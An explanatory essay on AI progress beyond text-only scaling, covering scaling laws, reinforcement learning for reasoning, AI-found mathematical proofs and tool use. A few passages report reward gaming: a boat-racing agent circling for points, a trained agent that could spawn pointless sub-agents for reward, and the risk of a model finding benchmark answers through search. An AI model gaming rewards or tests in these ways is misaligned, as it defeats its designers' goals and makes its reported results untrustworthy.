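# Multimodal models, tools and alternative architectures as sources of AI progress beyond text-only scaling

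## What text-only scaling is and how its rivals can be tested

Text-only scaling means improving a language model by pretraining it on more text, with more parameters and compute, and changing nothing else. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that predict text. Around 2020, developers found that predictions improved in a regular way as training runs grew, and this finding guided the field for some years.

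Besides training larger models on more text, developers of current systems add images and video to the training data, train the models on tasks with checkable answers, connect them to search engines and code interpreters, and sometimes change the design of the network. Other groups work on robots, on video models that predict what an action will do, on very small networks for puzzles, and on specialised networks for proteins and weather. People still disagree about how much of AI's usefulness comes from text and size, and how much comes from these other approaches.

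### How a language model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, most of which are pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts one English token at about 0.8 words. Other data, such as a patch of an image, can also become a token once it is turned into a list of numbers (a vector). The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and large models have billions of them.

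Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this trillions of times. Ordinary web pages can serve as training data because nobody has to label them by hand. The model is scored by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, averaged over the text. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

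Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Each token enters as a vector. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those the network computes to be relevant. A second block then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

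In a plain, or "dense", transformer, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward block into many sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

### What more compute buys

Pretraining a model takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the rule against a detailed count and found it accurate to about 10%. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters used for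 each token.

The rule leaves open how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), favoured size: with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 dense models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and came to a different answer. They fitted this formula, which people usually call the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built to test it:

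L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for finite training text. The recommendation was to increase N and D in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), on a different collection of web text, gives almost the same recommendation.

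Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³, operations, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. With ten times the compute, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss then falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86, which raises the typical probability of the right token from about 14.4% to about 15.5%.

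These constants need a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original plots, and fitted the formula again. They got:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The published version was inaccurate for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions, and their fitting software had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. Their published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although they used 20 themselves. The new fit gives about 20. The table compares the two versions and includes Gopher, an older and larger DeepMind model trained with roughly as much compute as Chinchilla.

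| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss, published constants | Loss, re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.92 |

On the re-estimate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.07. Neither figure is very reliable far outside the range of the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

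The bigger limitation is that the formula predicts loss, not what a model can do. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is only a few hundredths, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. A small change in loss can evidently accompany a large change in ability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the formula's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for training loss at a fixed training budget, and many developers deliberately go far past it because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to operate.

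### Other things that go by the name of scaling

People who credit an advance to "scaling" may mean more pretraining, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, or one of three other things that the formula above does not cover.

One is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks, and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The AI news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes a now common form in which the model practises in a "gym" of coding and mathematics problems with clear right answers that software can check. It credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The method needs a lot of compute, since a model may go through thousands of steps before it receives a single score. It has no D in the sense of C = 6ND, because the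 model produces its own attempts during training.

Another way to scale is to use more computation per answer. The developer leaves the parameters unchanged and lets the model write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose among them. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to produce each token, so a model of Chinchilla's size uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 49,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses fifty times as many.

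Tools are another source of progress. A model that uses a code interpreter to multiply gets the right product without having become any better at multiplying. A new release often changes several sources of progress at once, so its improvement over the last release is weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

### Running out of text

Following the Chinchilla advice takes about 3.2 times as much text for each tenfold increase in compute, and the supply of text is finite. In a 2024 revision of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume that only 10% to 40% of it is good enough to train on, and that repeated passes over the same text can stretch what remains by up to five times. This leaves an effective stock of roughly 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets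 at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median, or slightly earlier if they train on more text per parameter than Chinchilla recommends.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model on all the available text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly 100,000 times Chinchilla's compute. It is unclear how much would be lost by stopping there. Under the published formula, the limit on text would add only 0.03 to the model's loss at that point. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond Chinchilla's scale, and 0.03 of loss might still matter a great deal in practice.

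The forecast also covers only public text written by people. Villalobos and colleagues think progress could continue through synthetic data (text that models generate for training), more efficient learning, and transfer from other plentiful kinds of data. They estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Those conversions are rough, and scaling laws fitted to mixed data could test whether a token of video improves a model as much as a token of text.

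### Who expects what

While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. He left Meta in 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, is working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* traces this programme to a 2022 position paper.

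Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up SSI, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is back in an "age of research", "just with big computers". He dates the previous age of research from 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said that pretraining data will run out, and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. He sees a more fundamental problem in that models generalise much worse than people do, and gave the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours.

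Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until August 2026, when Alphabet made him the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). He takes a middle position on whether new breakthroughs are needed. Transformer quotes him as putting the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. In an interview with Big Technology, he leaned towards thinking that one or two more breakthroughs are needed, but also saw plenty of room left in existing methods and data.

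Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects scaling to be enough. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. On this view, clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic inputs: compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as training grows. He gave 90% odds that scaling would produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Most of his remaining doubt about the technology was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel.

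Amodei is defending something broader than text-only scaling as defined here, because his list of objectives includes reinforcement learning. He said that Anthropic sees the same steady gains from it as from pretraining, across a wide variety of tasks. Sutskever sees the same shift of compute into reinforcement learning but would rather not call it scaling. Part of their disagreement is therefore about the word "scaling", and the rest is about learning efficiency. Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models need trillions of tokens when people do not, but he guessed that this doesn't matter, because pretraining does some of the work that evolution did for humans.

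Patel reasonably objected that pretraining had public curves across many orders of magnitude of compute, while nobody has published an equivalent law for reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore have to take much of his claim on trust. But as Transformer notes, there is also little hard evidence for the sceptics' view that scaling is about to stop working.

### Grades of evidence

Forecasts like these are hard to test. It is easier to test whether a particular ingredient improved a particular system, but the public evidence on this varies widely in quality.

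The best evidence of cause is a controlled comparison, in which the models differ in only one ingredient and data and compute are otherwise matched. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one with 2.8 billion parameters and the other with 4.74 billion, using the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model, which was trained on more text for the same compute, ended with the lower loss. The result of such an experiment may not hold at other sizes. Kaplan and colleagues worked mostly with small models, many of them under 100 million parameters, and their advice did not hold for larger ones. At full scale, strict control is rare because hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model twice. Even the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is only nearly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser, the algorithm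 that adjusts the parameters, and in smaller tests that change alone improved results.

In a before-and-after comparison, a developer reports a system's scores before and after adding an ingredient, though other things may have changed too. For example, when OpenAI moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3, it raised the parameter count from 1.5 billion to 175 billion and also trained on far more internet text. Such a comparison shows how much better the later system is, but it can support a claim about the cause only as far as the developer discloses what else changed.

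A developer-reported score, such as Chinchilla's 67.5%, is weaker evidence still. It shows that a system reached a certain level under conditions the developer chose. By itself it doesn't show why, and it may not be comparable with a rival's score from a different set-up. Outsiders also have little to check it with. Besiroglu and colleagues could find the error in the Chinchilla constants only because the original paper had plotted its individual runs.

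Some claims rest on a demonstration without published measurements. The start-up Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, says its platform solved the problem of designing a strong, flexible and light sheet by proposing a 3D-printed one with layered scales like those of a butterfly's wing. When the Transformer reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial model, it produced something similar that looked passable to their untrained eyes. A demonstration can prove that a thing is possible, but not how often the system fails or whether a simpler one would have done as well.

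Use in practice is a different kind of evidence because it bears directly on usefulness, which benchmarks only approximate. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, which shows that it works outside the laboratory more convincingly than any test score could. But people also choose products for their price or because they come with something they already own. And because a deployed system combines many ingredients, we can't tell from the mileage how much of Waymo's success comes from its real driving data and how much from the billions of further miles its model has driven in simulation.

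## Reasoning models and the gains from reinforcement learning

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which comes closer than most models to a test of text-only scaling. OpenAI called it its largest chat model yet and attributed its gains to more pretraining compute and data, and to some changes to the architecture and optimiser (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, but Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of up to 4 or 5 trillion parameters. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, placed it one order of magnitude further along the scaling trend, according to The Decoder.

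OpenAI's reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whereas GPT-4.5 answers immediately. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1, in 2024, and the small o3-mini and the larger o3 in 2025. The table gives the scores OpenAI published with GPT-4.5, with its older chat model GPT-4o for comparison.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
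|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

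When OpenAI released its full-size reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 scored 91.6% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on GPQA, compared with 74.3% and 78.0% for o1.

Pretraining on a larger scale clearly helped. GPT-4.5 scored four times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, and it did far better on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, than o3-mini or even o1, which scored 47%. It also beat o3-mini by a wide margin on the freelance jobs, so reasoning training did not help with everything that involves code. But o3-mini did far better in mathematics, even though OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for it, compared with $150 for GPT-4.5.

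This comparison is between two products that may differ in more than their reasoning training. OpenAI has not said how the underlying models differ in size or data, and GPT-4.5 was also trained with some reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on people's preferences. Measuring what reasoning training adds requires a comparison in which the developer held pretraining fixed.

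### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

The Chinese company DeepSeek described such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Developers usually first train a base model to imitate worked solutions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek skipped this step and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

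One round of the training goes as follows.

1. The training program picks questions with known answers, and the model writes a group of answers to each one (16 in DeepSeek's run). It samples its tokens at random, so the answers differ.
2. Software scores every answer. For a mathematics problem it compares the final result with the right one, and for a programming problem it runs the code on test cases. A further reward goes to answers that keep the reasoning in a marked block ahead of the result. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
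3. The program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. This is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's own reward and the other two numbers come from the whole group.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. It caps the size of each change, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

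Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rarer. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

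DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is expected to score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and compute that the second network would need.

In the Nature version of the paper, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, and it started going back over its steps and trying other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

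DeepSeek reports that the training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.8 million to train V3. With less than 4% more training compute, the model went from well below GPT-4.5's score on this exam to more than twice GPT-4.5's score. The comparison is unusually clean because the pretrained network was the same before and after. The gain includes the effect of longer answers, which is hard to separate from the effect of the training because much of what the model learns in training is how to use a long answer well.

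R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its product, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. Next, the model generated many answers, and DeepSeek kept the best. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it mixed these with material on other subjects to make about 800,000 examples for another round of training by imitation. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests. Neural networks trained on human preferences scored the answers that no rule could check.

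### Does the training teach anything new?

R1-Zero could learn only from answers it had managed to produce, which suggests that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the pretrained model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025).

They used a measure called pass@k, in which the model makes k attempts at a problem and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. With a large k, the measure shows whether the model can solve the problem at all, even if it rarely does.

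In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves the first in 2% of its attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the success rate on the first to 60% but lowers it on the second to zero.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is twenty times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve one of the two problems. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was in the tens or hundreds. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' chains of reasoning, which suggests that training had mostly made the models more likely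 to use reasoning they could already produce. By contrast, distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, extended what the smaller model could solve.

One reply is that base models may reach some correct answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading some of the base models' solutions to hard questions, and they did find valid reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues had another language model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME exams,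 even at large k.

Another reply is that those training runs were too short or too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some of the mathematics that the starting model was already good at, pass@k at large k barely changed or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

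Neither side could fully inspect its models' pretraining data, so neither could be sure what a base model had already seen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this uncertainty by using small models and artificial reasoning problems, so the experimenters control all the training data. In this setting, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Practice on problems it had already mastered made the model more reliable but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. The model could transfer its reasoning to a new kind of subject matter only if pretraining had included at least a little of it. This controlled comparison explains fairly well why the earlier experiments disagreed, though toy problems may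 be a poor guide to frontier models.

The distinction matters less for usefulness than it may seem. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole proof succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is below 1%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the proof succeeds in 37% of attempts. Arguably, the base model could already produce the proof, but too rarely for anyone to have found it.

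### Open problems in mathematics

By late 2026, AI systems had proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. The first came in May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported results on other long-standing problems.

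In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, even when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. It was the first AI proof for one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Many OpenAI agents worked on the problem and found the proof after about 88 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

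OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. This record is unusually informative for a laboratory demonstration because it includes the failures.

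The Unique Games Conjecture was proved on the same day. It concerns puzzles made up of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard, and so presumably beyond any fast algorithm, to tell puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from those in which almost none can. As Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), this implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods. Rumours of the proof had spread beforehand, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

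Later in October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on. The proof settles half of another Millennium problem. The other half, whether the theory has a "mass gap" (a lowest possible energy above that of empty space), was still open in late November.

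On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, which gives tight control over how the prime numbers are spread out. An unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it that summer, though Anthropic reported that the model had raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that within a day dozens of people had compiled the proof and several independent programs had confirmed it.

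People contributed much more to some of these results than to others. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Riemann proof was a long collaboration between Levent Alpöge and Claude. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting. He says that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. That may be right about this proof, but it fits the October results poorly.

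Mathematics suits reinforcement learning well because software can check the answers, but the developers have disclosed too little to show how much of this we should credit to the method. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model" and says each took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between 1 and 20 million tokens. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, and OpenAI did not describe the model's size, pretraining data or reinforcement learning there. The results show what a reasoning model can do with a great deal of time to think, but we can't tell from them what the same pretrained network would have managed without reinforcement learning.

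In one case, the training data are also in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes, with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had seen the drafts they had put into Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer whether it had been trained on the drafts.

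It is also unclear how far these abilities extend beyond mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Training with automatic checks would help explain such an imbalance, because it gives a model the most practice on tasks whose answers are easiest to check.

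### What pretraining still contributes

None of this means that pretraining has stopped improving models. Chen said that GPT-4.5 performed about as OpenAI had predicted for its scale, and called it proof "that we can continue the scaling paradigm". OpenAI expected scaling pretraining and scaling reasoning to complement each other, because a more knowledgeable pretrained model would be a better starting point for reasoning training.

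DeepSeek ran similar reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller pretrained model from Alibaba, and it scored only 47.0% on AIME 2024, far below R1-Zero. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two models differ in much besides size. But when DeepSeek instead trained the same small model to imitate R1's written reasoning, it scored 72.6%. The small model could evidently learn the skill from examples but had trouble discovering it by trial and error.

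The economics of very large models are less favourable. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep offering the model to software developers because it was so expensive to run, and it withdrew that access within five months. A laboratory can pretrain a very large model and still prefer to sell a smaller one with more reasoning training.

Less public information is available for 2026. Amodei said in February that Anthropic sees the same steady gains from pretraining and from reinforcement learning, which implies that pretraining was still worth its cost, at least at Anthropic. In September OpenAI described a "step change" in the performance of the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which could equally have come from a larger pretraining run or from better reinforcement learning.

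### Learning without human text

R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples of reasoning, but it started from a network already trained on trillions of tokens, most of them written by people. According to Transformer, reinforcement learning refines how models reason over what they know and "does not teach them the world from scratch". David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, wants to remove the human text as well. In April 2026 he raised more than $1 billion for a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience.

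Silver's main precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017. Given the rules of chess but no human games, it learned by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. The same algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver argues that learning from experience lets a system discover strategies no person has thought of, without the limits it would inherit by imitating people.

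Chess is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can use the rules to simulate each move perfectly with almost no computation, and every game ends with a clear result. Running a company or a laboratory offers neither advantage. A learner that starts from nothing may also take a very long time to produce anything worth rewarding. Pretraining solved this problem for R1-Zero, which was already getting 15.6% of the AIME problems right when its reinforcement learning began.

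A system that learned only from its own rewards might pursue goals its designers did not intend. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer recounts, agents in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, thinks language models are probably easier to align because they pick up an approximation of human values from human writing. A system trained only on rewards would start without that approximation.

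Ineffable had no product by the middle of 2026, and Transformer expected that it would not have one for quite some time.

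## Search, code and checkers as tools for a language model

A search engine or a code interpreter can also improve a model's answers without further training. These tools provide what pretraining provides poorly or not at all, such as exact arithmetic and last week's news. If most of a system's usefulness came from its tools, a bigger pretraining run would be an expensive way to improve it.

### How a tool call works

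A language model can only produce text, so it needs separate software, usually called the harness, to open web pages and run programs for it. Suppose a user asks how many days passed between the Wright brothers' first flight, on 17 December 1903, and the first Moon landing, on 20 July 1969.

1. The harness puts a description of each available tool into the text the model reads, along with the format for calling it.
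2. Instead of an answer, the model writes a structured call, for example `{"tool": "python", "code": "from datetime import date; print((date(1969, 7, 20) - date(1903, 12, 17)).days)"}`.
3. The harness recognises the format, pauses the model and runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake can do little damage.
4. The code prints 23957, and the harness adds this to the text as a tool result.
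5. The model reads the longer text and continues. It could make another call, but here it has what it needs and answers "23,957 days".

The model had to identify the question as date arithmetic, write correct code and interpret the result, but the code did the subtraction. A search works the same way, except that it returns a list of web pages instead of a number.

On a long task the loop may run hundreds of times. The results pile up until they no longer fit in the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. The harness then has to drop or shorten something.

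### How models learn to use tools

*Toolformer* (2023), by Schick and colleagues at Meta, presented an early method for training a language model to use tools. The researchers gave GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, a few examples of calls to a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and Wikipedia search. The model then inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and a program carried them out. The researchers kept a call only if seeing its result lowered the model's loss on the words that followed by at least a set amount. For instance, they would keep a calculator call if its result helped the model predict the percentage in a sentence about survey results. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls included.

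On ASDiv, a set of school arithmetic problems, the trained model scored 14.8% with its tools switched off and 40.4% with them on. GPT-3, which is more than 25 times larger, scored 14.0% without tools. The first two scores come from the same network, so the difference between them measures only what the tools added.

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its model of the same name. The model first imitates generated examples of reasoning and precise tool calls. It then attempts whole tasks, including the tool calls, and learns from the outcomes much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. Long chains of tool calls tend to make this training unstable, and Moonshot found it essential to ignore any token whose probability had shifted too far since the model generated the attempt.

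A tool can also be another copy of a model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to split a big job among sub-agents that work in parallel and report back. It trained only the main agent and kept the sub-agents frozen, because a wrong final answer does not show which sub-agent caused it. The main agent tended to do everything alone, so Moonshot gave it an extra reward for creating sub-agents. That reward could lead it to create pointless ones, so Moonshot added another for subtasks that the sub-agents finished. Both rewards shrank to zero by the end of training. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the sub-agents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%, and in searches of this kind they cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5.

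### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It has 2,500 questions written by specialists in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields, and about one in seven includes an image. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Each question has a short, definite answer, so grading is easy.

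Moonshot's report gives scores for five models from late 2025 and early 2026. The last column shows how each did on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Exam without tools | Exam with tools | Gain (points) | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1% | 50.2% | 20.1 | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (text questions only) | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 43.2% | 12.4 | 44.1% |
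| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 72.1% |

Tools improved every model's results and changed the ranking. With tools, Kimi K2.5 moved from behind all three American models to ahead of them. Gemini 3 Pro had far more factual knowledge than the others and gained the least, perhaps because search often returned information it already had.

Comparing rows is risky because Moonshot tested its own model but took the rivals' exam scores from published results, so the tools and instructions may differ. According to the model card, Kimi K2.5 had search, web browsing and a code interpreter, and Moonshot instructed it to use them often and to verify anything uncertain. Part of its large gain may come from these instructions, and part from training for this kind of work.

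The comparison within Kimi K2.5's row is much better, because both columns use the same network. With tools, its score rose by about as much on text questions (from 31.5% to 51.8%) as on questions with images (from 21.3% to 39.8%). The model also uses more computation on each question when it searches and reads, so the tools are not quite the only difference. Search and code were added together, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

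### Answers that leak through search

A model with a search engine might find the exam's answers instead of working them out. The questions and answers are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Moonshot therefore blocked the whole site during the test.

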